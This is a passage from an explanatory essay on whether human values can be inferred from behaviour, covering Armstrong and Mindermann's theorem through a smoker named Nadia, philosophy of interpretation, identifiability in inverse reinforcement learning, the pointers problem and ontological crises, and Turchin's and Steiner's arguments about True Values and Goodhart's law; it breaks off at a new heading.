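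Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. We could count running time as well as length, which would penalise the contented smoker because her planner has to run the policy once for every available action. But a planner that has access to the reward function's code can avoid these repeated runs. We could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would allow an explanation in which Nadia is a sleepwalker on weekdays and a contented smoker at weekends.

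### The account we believe

Most people who knew Nadia would say that she wants to stop and is impulsive. We can write this down as a pair too. Her reward function gives 4 to smoking a cigarette on a bad evening, 0.5 to smoking one on a good evening, and 10 to waking up with a clear chest. (We can divide everything by 10 to stay within Armstrong and Mindermann's limits.) Her planner shrinks rewards that lie in the future, so that a reward of u that is d hours away counts for

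u / (1 + d).

At eight in the morning, a cigarette at six that evening counts for 4/11, or 0.36, even if the evening will be a bad one. A clear chest at seven the next morning counts for 10/24, or 0.42, so she throws the packet away. At six on a bad evening, the cigarette counts for 4 and the clear chest for 10/14, or 0.71, so she buys cigarettes. On a good evening, the cigarette counts for only 0.5, which is less than the clear chest, so she doesn't buy any.

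This account of Nadia is short because the example is small. Armstrong and Mindermann think a realistic account would be much more complex than the strange pairs, because it would have to specify the exact size of each of her biases, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for getting from a policy to a sensible account of the person. These are decent arguments, but Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim about complexity a conjecture, and their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the account of Nadia as an impulsive quitter were as simple as any other pair, it would still tie with the three strange pairs and with its own reversal.

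We believe in her partly because we already assume something about what values are. People ordinarily take values to guide what someone does, and the sleepwalker's don't guide anything. We can also dismiss the contrarian if we assume that people's values draw them towards things, because he is then just the contented smoker with the signs reversed. Similarly, an engineer can program a delivery van to minimise cost instead of maximising reward, and nobody concludes that the van's real goal is high cost.

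However, this leaves the contented smoker and the impulsive quitter. The dispute between Nadia's friend and her sister is roughly about these two. The contented smoker wants different things at breakfast and at six o'clock, while the impulsive quitter wants the same things all day but plans badly. Anyone who thinks that values outlast urges will favour the impulsive quitter as the explanation, but we can't learn that values outlast urges from Nadia's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they infer that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want.

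### Quine, Davidson and Lewis

Philosophers had already met this problem in language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. They say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "rabbit parts still attached to one another". Pointing won't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its attached parts. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them right. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the same idea from words to beliefs.

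Suppose a man points at a whale and says "fish". He may believe that whales are fish, or he may use "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and he compared this to decision theory, which treats choices as the product of beliefs and desires. He proposed that the interpreter start from the principle of charity, which assumes that the man is mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable, and look for meanings that fit this assumption.

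David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more than behaviour to work with. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each of his particles, his whole physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. She has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts, and Lewis thought she would need principles to do so. His principle of charity requires her to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have if we had his history. His principle of rationalisation requires her to choose beliefs and desires that make sense of what Karl does.

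These principles favour different interpretations of Nadia. Rationalisation favours seeing her as a contented smoker, because then she never acts against her own desires. Charity favours seeing her as an impulsive quitter, provided that we would want to stop in her place. An interpreter who would happily keep smoking could apply charity just as faithfully and agree with the friend. Charity relies on the interpreter's own outlook, which is useful when he resembles the person he is interpreting but risky when he doesn't.

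Adrian Piper also warns in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that if we adjust the principles to fit whatever Karl does, all of his behaviour will confirm them, and they won't help us understand him. For example, a reward function that copies the actions of Nadia, the contented smoker, makes her rational by definition.

In a postscript, Lewis (1983) said that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being. The same point helps with Nadia, because plenty of people have smoked as she does, stopped, and said afterwards that they were glad. But we know that they were glad only because we interpret them much as we interpret Nadia. Even so, Lewis held that if someone proved that two quite different accounts of Karl could satisfy all our principles perfectly, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

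### Evidence from brains and evolution

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so one reply is to look inside the person. Their appendix has a good example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe, judging by his confidence, that he has the two cards. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls either way.

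Suppose Alice runs on a computer program that we can read. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. Nadia's brain has no named parts, so a neuroscientist who finds cells that fire when she sees a packet still has to decide whether they represent something she values, a craving, or only the expectation of nicotine.

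Despite that difficulty, we could learn a great deal from the brain. A mechanism that weighs cigarettes against health would look different from one that follows a list, so we could rule out the sleepwalker. We would have to assume that a correct account of Nadia's planner and values matches parts of her that work that way. Scientists make similar assumptions whenever they explain how an organ or a machine works, and this one is easier to defend than a preference for short programs.

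Evolution is less help in working out what Nadia wants, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but behaved exactly like one that wanted to eat would leave just as many offspring. So before we can infer from evolution that Nadia wants food, company and safety, we need some assumption that rules out animals that consistently act against their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that human goals differ from what natural selection favours, and people's use of contraception is evidence for this.

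### Better models of people's mistakes

Researchers have also tried to improve on the usual assumption that people's mistakes are random. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, infers from people's behaviour the biases that come from limited attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even earlier work that allowed for people's uncertainty and biases assumed their policies stay fixed. It models someone who is still learning, as Nadia is while she finds out what a month without cigarettes is like.

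In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method for inferring preferences and impulsiveness together. In one of their examples, a man wants a healthy meal but gives in if he passes a doughnut shop, so he takes a longer route to avoid it. The detour would waste time for someone who didn't mind eating doughnuts, so the method can use it as evidence that he foresees the temptation and wants to avoid it. Nadia sometimes takes the long way home, which seems to support her sister.

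But the inference depends on what the model leaves out. It assigns rewards to meals but none to choosing a particular street. If Nadia's reward function could include a fondness for quiet roads on exactly the evenings when she feels like smoking, the detour would prove nothing. Such a fondness would be implausible, and a researcher is right to leave it out, but she rules it out before looking at the data.

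Resource rationality, which treats mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought, has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that it could in theory explain many apparent errors, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also have to separate the limits on Nadia's thinking from her tastes. If she grabs a cigarette when she is tired, she may be saving herself the effort of thinking, or she may like cigarettes most when she is tired.

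### Watching the same person in different places

In AI, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have a closely related approach called dynamic discrete choice. Researchers in both fields usually assume a planner, then ask whether the reward function is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would single it out.

Even with the planner settled, data from one environment isn't enough. Suppose that a certain reward function fits Nadia. We add 5 points for entering the shop and take away 5 for whatever she does once she is inside. If we ignore discounting, every visit to the shop now earns her exactly what it did before, so she behaves in the same way. The general recipe is

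r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is her situation, a is her action, s′ is the situation that follows, β is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one, and E is the average over what might happen. We can choose any function h we like. In the example, h is 5 in the shop and 0 everywhere else.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open for a planner that usually picks good actions, with a known amount of randomness. With three situations and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find. The policy gives only three independent numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each situation, so the rewards still have three degrees of freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that even richer data would not remove this freedom, and *Fast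 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions. One way to choose among the reward functions that fit the policy is to prefer certain kinds. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for rewards that can vary over time, favouring those that change only rarely or that combine a small number of features.

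A better remedy is to watch the same person somewhere else. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward function, apart from a constant that makes no difference. This works because the added points cancel only if they are chosen to fit where each action is likely to lead. If Nadia moves to a town where her walk home leads somewhere else, the old h will generally stop cancelling. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives similar conditions for several people who share a reward function but act in different surroundings.

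Results like these have practical uses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting route recommendations were 16 to 24 percent better on the study's measure. The assumptions behind such work seem safe enough for journeys, because most drivers want to reach the place they drive to.

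They can't settle the argument about Nadia, because they all take the planner as given. Her policy already includes what she would do in every other town, and the contented smoker, the contrarian and the sleepwalker fit it there too. Rawat and Rust mention a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is the contented smoker again, with some randomness added. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same behaviour, instead of trying to recover the exact one. That is a sensible aim for an engineer, but it doesn't rule out the contented smoker, who fits the same behaviour.

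Beliefs also make it hard to infer values from behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once, so researchers have to assume some of them. In one study, researchers could infer what professional tennis players believe about where to serve because it is reasonable to assume that the players want to win the game, but no assumption about what Nadia wants from her evenings would be as safe.

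Even if we know for certain what someone wants, we can't always tell what he believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments and always aims for the best result. It knows how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen. Some new patients take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of how blood pressure affects treatment fit all the earlier patients but make different predictions for the new ones. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of the new cases and the second in 80 percent. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80 percent and the second in 40 percent. An observer can't tell which model the system uses, so he can't tell which treatment it will choose. The paper also shows that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice,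 so we can still learn something about beliefs from behaviour.

### What the theorem leaves open

Someone could accept all of this and still think there is a fact about what Nadia values. Alice's decision to call fits both love and money, but she is running only one of the two programs. If an observer can't tell which, that shows a limit on what can be learned by watching someone play poker. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof couldn't show that Nadia has no reward function, because it starts by describing a person as a planner with a reward function. It shows that behaviour can't identify which reward function she has.

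Lewis's Karl is a harder test because Karl's interpreter has all the physical facts, not just a list of actions. Nobody has proved that two accounts of Karl could fit those facts and every reasonable principle of interpretation equally well. If they did, it would be much more tempting to say that neither was the true one.

*Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched space thoroughly enough to rule it out, but either it is there or it isn't. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone knows what Maradona did and which team went through, so anyone who still says that England really won is arguing about what should count as winning. If Nadia's values are like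 the teapot, her sister may be right about them even though she could never prove it by watching Nadia. If they are like the match, her sister and her friend could know everything about Nadia's brain and still disagree. The theorem is true in both cases, so it does not by itself show that Nadia has no True Values.

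## Valuing things that exist only in one's picture of the world

Suppose we could read a complete list of what Nadia values, instead of inferring it from what she buys. One entry is that Tom, an old friend who moved abroad, is happy. Nadia has never observed Tom's happiness, but has inferred it from his messages and his laughter on the phone. Statisticians use the term *latent variable* for a quantity that someone infers but never directly observes. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that most of what people value is of this kind, which makes it hard to say what satisfying their values would involve.

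### What the value is about

Nadia values Tom's happiness, not her observations of it. If Tom were miserable but hid it well, she would hear the same laugh and still not have what she wants. Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide that nobody reports. He ranks those worlds as high as peaceful ones, because the pictures look alike, and marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The system might conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

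Nadia doesn't value arrangements of particles either. The positions of all the particles may well determine whether Tom is happy, but people cared about their friends' happiness long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. She would care about a list of those positions only for what she could learn from it about Tom.

That leaves the things in her own picture of the world, such as people, moods and trees. Wentworth's simplified version treats her as someone who satisfies utility theory perfectly. Write M for her model of the world, o for what she has observed, and x for Tom's happiness. She chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

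E[u(x) | o, a, M].

This is only her estimate of how well things will go. She wants u(x) itself to be high. If she wanted only a high estimate, we could help her by forging cheerful letters from Tom. But x is a variable in her model, and if nothing in the world corresponds to it, it is unclear what its true value could be.

To Nadia, x feels like something in the world that her concept points to and that she can learn about, rather than a variable in her model. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, her variables correspond to in the world or in a better model of it, and what "correspond" means. Anyone who wants to help her needs an answer, because relying on her model means sharing her mistakes about how the world works, but a better model may contain nothing that her values apply to.

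Behaviour is even weaker evidence of values here than in the previous section. Nadia would like strangers in Lima to be happy, but nothing she does affects them. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person, a choice that affects only Tom changes only Tom's term, and she can make it without thinking about Lima. So even if we knew she was perfectly rational, we couldn't infer from her choices how much she cares about people she will never affect.

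### A friend's happiness

A doctor who understood Tom's brain thoroughly might describe him without using the word "happiness", but we would expect to find his happiness somewhere in her description. Wentworth makes a similar point about trees. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that the same pattern keeps appearing on Earth, and that it can learn something about one tree by examining another.

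*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one person's variable is certain to have a counterpart in another's model. The two people make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but they may use different variables to explain how the parts are related. The first person must be able to work out her variable from either part alone, and once she knows it, she must learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it at either end of the container, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules at one end from those at the other.

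To prove this, suppose the second person uses another variable, B, that also accounts for everything the two ends have in common. Once we fix B, the two ends are independent, yet they still give the same temperature. Two independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither can vary, so fixing B must also fix the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only variables that meet both conditions have this guarantee.

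Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, but the result still holds approximately when the errors are small. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

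Happiness fits the theorem's conditions less well than temperature does. Tom may be cheerful on the phone and low at home, and a bad night's sleep could affect both his calls and his evenings without making him unhappy. We can't tell from the theorem which everyday concepts come close enough to meeting its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have already picked out most of the likely meanings, and that artificial neural networks seem to contain many of the concepts people use. This is good evidence that people's concepts of dogs and chairs have counterparts in other models, but weaker evidence that their concept of happiness does.

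If Nadia's concept does have a counterpart, her value is satisfied when Tom has it, whether or not she ever hears about it. She can trust the doctor's judgement of Tom's mood over her own without understanding the doctor's model.

She might still worry that happiness is only neurons firing, and so what she cared about doesn't exist. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, recommends that when something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should by default value what it's made of in the same way. We don't conclude that there are no socks when we learn that they are made of threads. This seems sensible, but, as the article acknowledges, consistency doesn't require it. Someone who stopped caring about happiness when he learned about neurons could still have consistent values.

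### The purity of a bloodline

Edmund, a fictional baronet, wants to keep his family's blood pure. He believes that parents pass noble blood to their children, that it carries courage and good judgement, and that marrying outsiders dilutes it. He thinks of purity as a single thing that each marriage either preserves or damages.

A geneticist would tell Edmund that he was wrong to assume that three things go together: unbroken descent from the first baronet, the share of the first baronet's DNA that the family still carries, and the bravery and good sense of its members. A child gets half of its DNA from each parent, so after ten generations without marriages between relatives, the first baronet's expected share is 1/2¹⁰, or about a tenth of one percent, even if the line of descent is unbroken. Marrying cousins would raise the share, but also the risk of inherited disease.

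Anyone who wants to give Edmund what he values must now decide which of these to preserve. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the same difficulty with a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When the machine learns that atoms have nuclei, counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon seems natural. That would include carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. Physics can fully describe carbon-14, but it can't settle whether diamond made of it should count. People face a similar question when they learn that chimpanzees have some, but not all, of the mental abilities that are their reason for caring about other people. When we redraw the boundaries of a concept we care about, we are partly deciding what to value.

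Edmund's other attitudes may help show which part of purity he values most. If it would horrify him to learn that his great-grandfather was secretly the son of a groom, even though every baronet since had been brave, then he cares more about descent than about courage. But his attitudes may not settle every choice between descent, DNA and character. We could ask him, but he might form his answer on the spot, as people seem to do when they price a bet. In that case he valued purity, but there was no fact about which part of it he valued most before we asked. He might also decide that none of the parts is worth caring about. Many of us would be glad if he did, but that is a judgement about what is good, not about what he values.

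### The favour of a god

An ancient Greek sailor pours wine into the sea before every voyage to win Poseidon's favour. If he wants that favour only to get home safely, an accurate weather forecast would serve him better. But suppose he also wants it for its own sake, as a man might want his father's respect. A better model of the sea would include winds and currents, but neither Poseidon nor anything he could turn out to be made of.

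We could tell the sailor that Poseidon is delighted with him. He would feel satisfied, but he wanted the god's favour, not the belief that he had it. We could also offer him something related, such as his shipmates' respect. He may well value that too, but it is a different value, and nothing we can do would satisfy the original one.

He can still act. If he becomes certain that there is no Poseidon, Poseidon's favour can't make one action better than another, so he chooses by his other values. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a one in a million chance that pouring the wine will win the god's favour, and that he values the favour at 100 and drinking the wine at 1. Pouring the wine has an expected utility of 0.0001 and drinking it has 1, so he drinks it.

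But if Poseidon's favour were the only thing he valued, he would pour the wine however small the chance that Poseidon existed. Arbital describes a diamond-making machine with this problem. It can recognise carbon only as one of the basic ingredients of the universe, so when it gets evidence that atoms have parts, it keeps acting on the tiny chance that carbon is basic after all, instead of making ordinary diamonds.

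People usually value many things, but several of their values may depend on one belief. LessWrong's entry *ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example, in which a believer's goals suddenly stop making sense and have to be rebuilt. If the sailor has kept his promises only because he believed Poseidon punishes oath-breakers, he will have to ask whether he has any other reason to keep them once he stops believing in Poseidon. But he still has his ship, his family and his shipmates to care about.

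### Carrying a value into a new model

The phrase "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. If a programmer defines the agent's goal in terms of one model and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate the goal into the new model.

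His method translates each state of the new model back into the old one and then uses the old scores. Because the translation can be uncertain, the new utility of a state s is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t),

where φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s counts as the old state t, and the sum covers all the old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation from the old model to the new one, and has a computer search for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch between the models. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should match.

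He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation the computer found was as follows:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
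| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which is what most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place instead, the new fourth place would get 1 and the middle of the corridor about 0.5. These utilities are a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to believe the agent had wanted exactly that all along.

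De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for work on the subject and calls it ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of states, and large models require too much computation. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible movements stay the same. Even for the corridor, the search reached several different answers, and he reports the best of ten runs.

The method would also have trouble with Edmund and the sailor. The choice of φ depends only on how the two models work, not on the agent's goal, so the method would not use evidence that Edmund cares more about descent than about courage. It also has to match every new state with old ones, so it can never return the answer that nothing corresponds. In the sailor's old model, the sea is calm when Poseidon is pleased and rough when he is angry. The translation that best preserved the sailor's predictions would probably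 treat calm weather as Poseidon's favour. That would suit a sailor who only wanted to get home, but not one who wanted the god to think well of him. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Whether talking is enough

People seem to solve this problem every day. When Nadia says she hopes Tom is happy, her sister knows what she means without any theory of corresponding variables. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can usually tell too. So perhaps we can find the counterpart of a concept just by talking about it.

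For Tom's happiness, this is largely right. Conversation works well when people already share most of what they need to understand one another. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) models this with two people who each build their concepts from a set of basic dimensions. Concepts built from shared dimensions mostly keep their meaning when one person communicates them to the other, and the rest are largely lost. A philosopher and an engineer can discuss whether an argument or a design is robust, but the engineer's "von Mises stress", a measure of how close a metal part is to giving way, means little to the philosopher. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes Quine's problem about translation in similar terms, and suggests asking which parts of the mapping between two people's models work and which don't. Edmund and the geneticist could learn a lot by asking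 this.

But we can understand a concept without finding anything that corresponds to it. A historian of Greek religion might know exactly what the sailor means by Poseidon's favour and still have no way to get it for him. The geneticist could understand everything Edmund believes about purity, including his belief that its parts go together, without learning which part to preserve.

A machine that learns from language also learns people's mistakes. If people often take quiet neighbours for contented ones, a machine trained to predict what people say will call those neighbours contented too. Nadia wants Tom to be happy, not to be someone people would call happy. We can learn what she means by "happy" by talking, but we may need to know a lot about Tom's mind to tell whether the word applies to him.

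### Real wants with missing objects

The sailor valued Poseidon's favour even though there was no such thing. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier argued that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. The planet became known as Vulcan, and astronomers later travelled to eclipses to look for it. It didn't exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it in 1915. But some of those astronomers wanted to find Vulcan, and we need that fact to explain where they pointed their telescopes. It would be false to say they were hoping to find a new moon of Saturn.

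In the same way, whether the sailor values Poseidon's favour depends on the sailor, though he can only have it if Poseidon exists. So it can be a fact about a person that he values something, even if that thing doesn't exist. Someone could still doubt that there are facts about what the sailor values, perhaps because he might behave the same way if he only wanted a safe voyage, but that doubt would apply equally if Poseidon were real.

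## The argument that values are not objects in the world

It seemed safe to say that the sailor wanted Poseidon's favour, even though Poseidon doesn't exist. Alexey Turchin and Charlie Steiner, two writers on AI safety, have questioned what sort of fact the sailor's want could be. They deny that each person contains a definite set of values that an investigator could find, though they accept everything we could observe about the sailor or Nadia and agree that people find it useful to talk about values.

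### Values as descriptions

After surveying theories of human values with Denkenberger, Turchin concluded that the theories shared a doubtful assumption. They all supposed that we could compress a person's motivation into one simple, stable model, and only one. In 2019 he argued that human values do not actually exist, roughly as follows:

1. To learn someone's values, we need something that exists whether or not anyone is looking, stays fairly stable, predicts her choices, and takes far less information to state than her whole brain.
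2. A description isn't like that, because it depends on who is describing and how closely they look.
3. Our evidence about values comes from speech, private thoughts, emotions, behaviour and the brain, and these need not agree on one set.
4. The brain doesn't store values separately from everything else in the mind.
5. So values are useful descriptions and not real objects.

Turchin illustrates the second premise with a mountain that has several summits. We could describe it as one mountain, two or three, depending on how much detail we include. By contrast, a program with a utility function written into it has that function no matter how anyone describes it.

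But two surveyors who count the mountains differently can still agree about every height and slope, and neither would conclude that mountains don't exist. A walker who expects flat ground is wrong under either count. If values are like mountains, we may partly decide how many Nadia has and where one stops and the next begins, but not whether she has any. Turchin accepts some of this. He says we can't choose descriptions arbitrarily, because some levels of description fit reality better than others, and he counts people's stated preferences as one of the better levels. He mainly doubts that there is a deeper level of "true values" that produces what people say.

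Nadia fits his third premise well, since her words, purchases and feelings already conflict, and she might privately think she would keep smoking if nobody minded. Turchin explains how each kind of evidence can mislead. People try to look good when they speak, and they lie to themselves when they think. Opposite wishes can cancel out, so a man who wants to eat cake and also wants to diet does nothing, and an observer learns about neither wish.

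These explanations are in tension with his conclusion. Turchin says, for example, that if we judged people by their emotions, we would overestimate the wishes they suppress and underestimate their rational preferences. But we can only overestimate something that has a correct size. He is more persuasive when he says that an observer has to decide which evidence to believe, such as Nadia's considered opinion or her impulses, and that this decision is partly about what ought to count. If two thermometers disagree, we can find out which is broken, but it is much less clear how we could find out whether Nadia's statements or her purchases misrepresent her values.

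The fourth premise sets too high a standard. Turchin says values could exist only if we could point to a part of the brain that held them as explicit rules. But Nadia can swim, even though nobody could point to a part of her brain that holds a list of rules for swimming, and she swims using balance, memory and muscles that she also uses for other things.

Turchin also argues that values predict behaviour poorly, citing the hurried seminary students and the Stanford Prison Experiment. The prison experiment is bad evidence for this, and the students may have had stable values. He guesses that a list of someone's preferences might predict 80 percent of her choices, which suggests that the list describes something real. He worries more about the other choices, such as whether people should copy their minds into computers, because those matter most if we hand decisions to a powerful machine. That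 is a good reason not to rely on the list in strange situations, but it doesn't show that the list is false in ordinary ones.

### Five choices about Nadia

Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts, has a tighter argument. People don't have their values written in a programming language on the inside of their skulls, he says, so anyone who wants to know them has to infer them. An early version of his opening post listed five things that the answer depends on:

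- what state the environment is in
- which physical system we are studying
- how we make inferences from that system
- how we resolve inconsistencies
- how we extend the results to new situations

Steiner claims that different modelling choices can lead to very different values, and that no single way of making those choices is privileged. Philosophers would call the resulting values *theory-laden*, meaning that they depend on modelling choices that the evidence doesn't dictate. Steiner concludes that people have no True Values.

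Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, have the same complete record of Nadia's life and brain, and each makes the five choices sensibly.

| Choice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Quiet mornings, when nothing tempts her | An ordinary week, with the shop and the office steps |
| Physical system | Nadia without her nicotine dependence | Nadia as she is |
| Inference | Trusts what she says and treats purchases as lapses | Trusts what she does and treats speech as one more action |
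| Conflicts | Sides with the wish she would rather keep | Sides with the wish that moves her more often |
| New situations | Follows her reasons | Follows her habits |

Ana and Ben agree on everything in the record, but Ana concludes that Nadia values her health more than smoking, and Ben concludes the opposite. If a hospital that bans smoking offers Nadia a job, Ana will say the job suits her and Ben will say it doesn't.

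Ana and Ben differ on all five choices, but differing on one can be enough. Suppose we could measure the strength of Nadia's wishes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Time | Wish to stop | Wish to smoke | Part of the wish to smoke that comes from dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Afternoon on the steps | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Bad evening | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If we use only the mornings, the wish to stop is stronger, by 8 to 1. If we average all three times, the wish to smoke is stronger, by 5.3 to 5. If we then leave out the part of the wish to smoke that comes from dependence, the wish to stop is stronger again, by 5 to 2.7. We changed only one choice each time and never corrected a measurement.

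Nadia's own wishes might settle whether to count her craving. She would take a pill to remove it, so perhaps we should leave it out. Steiner calls a wish like this a meta-preference, meaning a preference about how others should work out her preferences, and he thinks we should rely heavily on such wishes when we choose a method. But we have to infer these wishes too. Ana takes Nadia's remark about the pill at face value, while Ben thinks it is the sort of thing smokers say. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner admits that his approach refers to itself in this way and says he finds that acceptable. He also expects the result of such a process to depend on where it starts.

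Steiner needs only the claim that there are several good ways of making the choices and that they disagree. He doesn't prove the stronger claim that no way is privileged, and some ways are plainly bad, such as studying Nadia only while she is under anaesthetic. The weaker claim seems true at present, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out one obvious way to choose between the good ways, collecting more of Nadia's behaviour. The weaker claim could become false if someone found a good reason to reject Ben's choices or Ana's.

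### Goodhart's law without a true target

Steiner came to this argument through Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one of Steiner's examples, trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces to earn more fish.

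A measure can mislead us even when nobody games it. Suppose that a plan's measured score M is the sum of its true worth G and some random error e:

M = G + e.

If G and e are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then the average worth of plans that score M is

E[G | M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, plans that score 10 are worth only 5 on average. By choosing plans with high scores, we also choose plans with lucky errors.

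A measure can fail in worse ways. It may match our goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, or we may find a way to improve the score without advancing the goal. The number of cigarettes Nadia smokes is a fair guide to how well she is looking after herself, but we could bring it to zero by locking her in a cabin.

In each of these cases, we compare the measure with something we really want. Steiner calls this "Absolute Goodhart". Applying it to value learning assumes that a person has True Values, which are the true goal, and that the measure is whatever a machine has learned about them. Any small difference between the two could become large once the machine pursues its version hard enough, so value learning seems bound to fail. If people have no True Values, the machine's version has no such goal to differ from.

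His alternative, "Relative Goodhart", compares one model of a person's values only with other models of them. If we make the world extremely good according to one model, it will often be bad according to others. We can adapt the same arithmetic. Let Ana's score for a plan be A = C + a and Ben's be B = C + b, where C is what their scores have in common and a and b are independent. We call a and b differences rather than errors because neither researcher need be wrong. If C, a and b have the same variance, plans that one researcher scores at 10 get 5 from the other on average.

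The disappointment occurs in both directions. With a true goal it would occur in only one, because if we could choose plans truly worth 10, their measured scores would also average 10. C is only what Ana and Ben happen to share, and a third researcher might share less with them. A believer in True Values might still reply that C is the true goal, but we would have to know which researchers to include before we could call their common ground Nadia's True Values.

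The two versions give the same answer about the dolphins, because in every sensible model of the trainers they wanted a clean pool. They give different answers when sensible models conflict. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a machine that went by the average would serve this meal rather than one that all ten models rated at 9. Steiner says averaging would be right if one of the models were true and we didn't know which. He thinks none of them is true, so he would give more weight to the low scores.

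His caution is sensible, but someone who believes in True Values can share it. She could say that a model which rates a meal at 1,000 out of 10 has probably broken down, and ignore the rating. She could also refuse to take large risks with other people's meals.

### What counts as failure

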